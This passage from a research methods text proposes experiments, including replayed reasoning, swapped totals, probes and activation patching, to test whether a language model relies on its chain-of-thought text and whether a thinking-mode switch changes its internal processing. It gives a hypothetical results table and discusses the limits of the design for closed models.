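A model forced to answer cannot check its work first, so testing the claim about self-monitoring requires extra runs. In these, the researcher lets the model continue freely after the text, counts how often it checks its work, and uses a probe to estimate its confidence.

| Text | Context change | Use of the text | Mode change | Self-monitoring state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
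| None | Baseline | Near guessing | No difference possible | Low confidence |
| Filler | Hidden states differ from baseline | Near guessing | Little or no effect beyond the tags' | Low confidence, more checks |
| Other question | Differ | Near guessing | Possible effect, if mode alters how the model reads any reasoning | Low confidence, more checks |
| Shuffled | Differ | Mostly correct, if the totals survive | Effect beyond the tags' | Confidence follows the model's own accuracy |
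| Own reasoning | Differ | Correct | Clearest effect beyond the tags' | High confidence if the count is right, few checks |
| Summary | Differ | Correct | Small effect, with little left to process | High confidence, few checks |
| Own reasoning, totals swapped | Differ | Answer follows the swapped totals | The modes follow the totals to different degrees | Lower confidence, more checks and corrections |

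The predictions in the last column must hold if the model has a self-monitoring state, but they could also hold if the model is only responding to the text. Ruling this out requires the double test described earlier, which varies the internal state and the checking phrase separately.

### One imagined outcome

Suppose the researcher tests 200 problems and gets these percentages of correct answers:

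| Text | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 56 |
| Filler | 55 | 56 |
| Other question | 55 | 55 |
| Shuffled | 92 | 91 |
| Own reasoning | 97 | 94 |
| Summary | 98 | 98 |
| Own reasoning, totals swapped | 7 | 6 |

The results are strong evidence that the model uses the text of the chain of thought. Filler is no better than no text, so extra length alone doesn't help. Relevant content adds 42 points with thinking on and 39 with it off. Swapping the totals makes the model choose the wrong letter on at least 93% of problems, as expected if it reads its answer from them. The order of the sentences matters little, and one line with the totals works as well as the whole chain.

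The evidence on mode is less clear. With its own reasoning, the model scores three points higher with thinking on than off, a net difference of six problems. That difference could arise, for example, if the model solved eight problems only with thinking on and two only with thinking off. If mode had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur 11% of the time.

The margin is more sensitive because it also registers changes too small to alter the answer. Suppose turning thinking on raises it by 0.30 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 across 200 problems. The standard error is 1.5/√200 = 0.11, so the difference is 2.8 standard errors from zero and unlikely to be due to chance. But if moving the ordinary tags raises the margin by 0.24, the mode effect is 0.06. If its standard deviation is 2.1, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.23 to 0.35.

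The researcher should then conclude that the switch has a slight effect on the answer, and that most or all of this effect is what any pair of tags would produce. If relevant content raises the margin by 9, the interval also excludes a mode effect larger than about 4% of the effect of content. If the tags had made no difference, the remaining 0.30 would support a mode change. The case would be stronger if patching in the text's hidden states from the thinking run restored most of that difference and patching in those from the tag runs did not.

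Suppose we let the model continue, and it checks its work after 60% of the chains with swapped totals and 20% of the unaltered ones. This difference could come from a self-monitoring state, or from the model only comparing the totals with the counts above them.

### What the design can't reach

Outsiders can't run most of this test on closed models, because they have no access to the hidden states. They may not even be able to turn reasoning off completely. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares the two modes in five families of models by changing a setting in each provider's interface, but the lowest setting for Google's Gemini 3 Flash preview reduces reasoning to very little rather than turning it off. Shan and colleagues suggest studying closed models by instructing them to write intermediate results that researchers can verify. That could test whether a model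 uses the text it writes, but not whether its internal processing switches to a different mode.

Replay also doesn't test how the model chooses what to write. If the switch strongly affects that choice but not how the model reads a finished chain, replay would show no mode change, even if the switch greatly improves the model's answers in ordinary use.

A null result covers only the chosen measures, since a mode could alter a combination of hidden states that no probe, head or distance detects. Comparing the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just two letters, would reduce the risk of missing a difference. If those probabilities matched in both modes at every position, any remaining internal difference would not affect the next token, though it could still affect later text.
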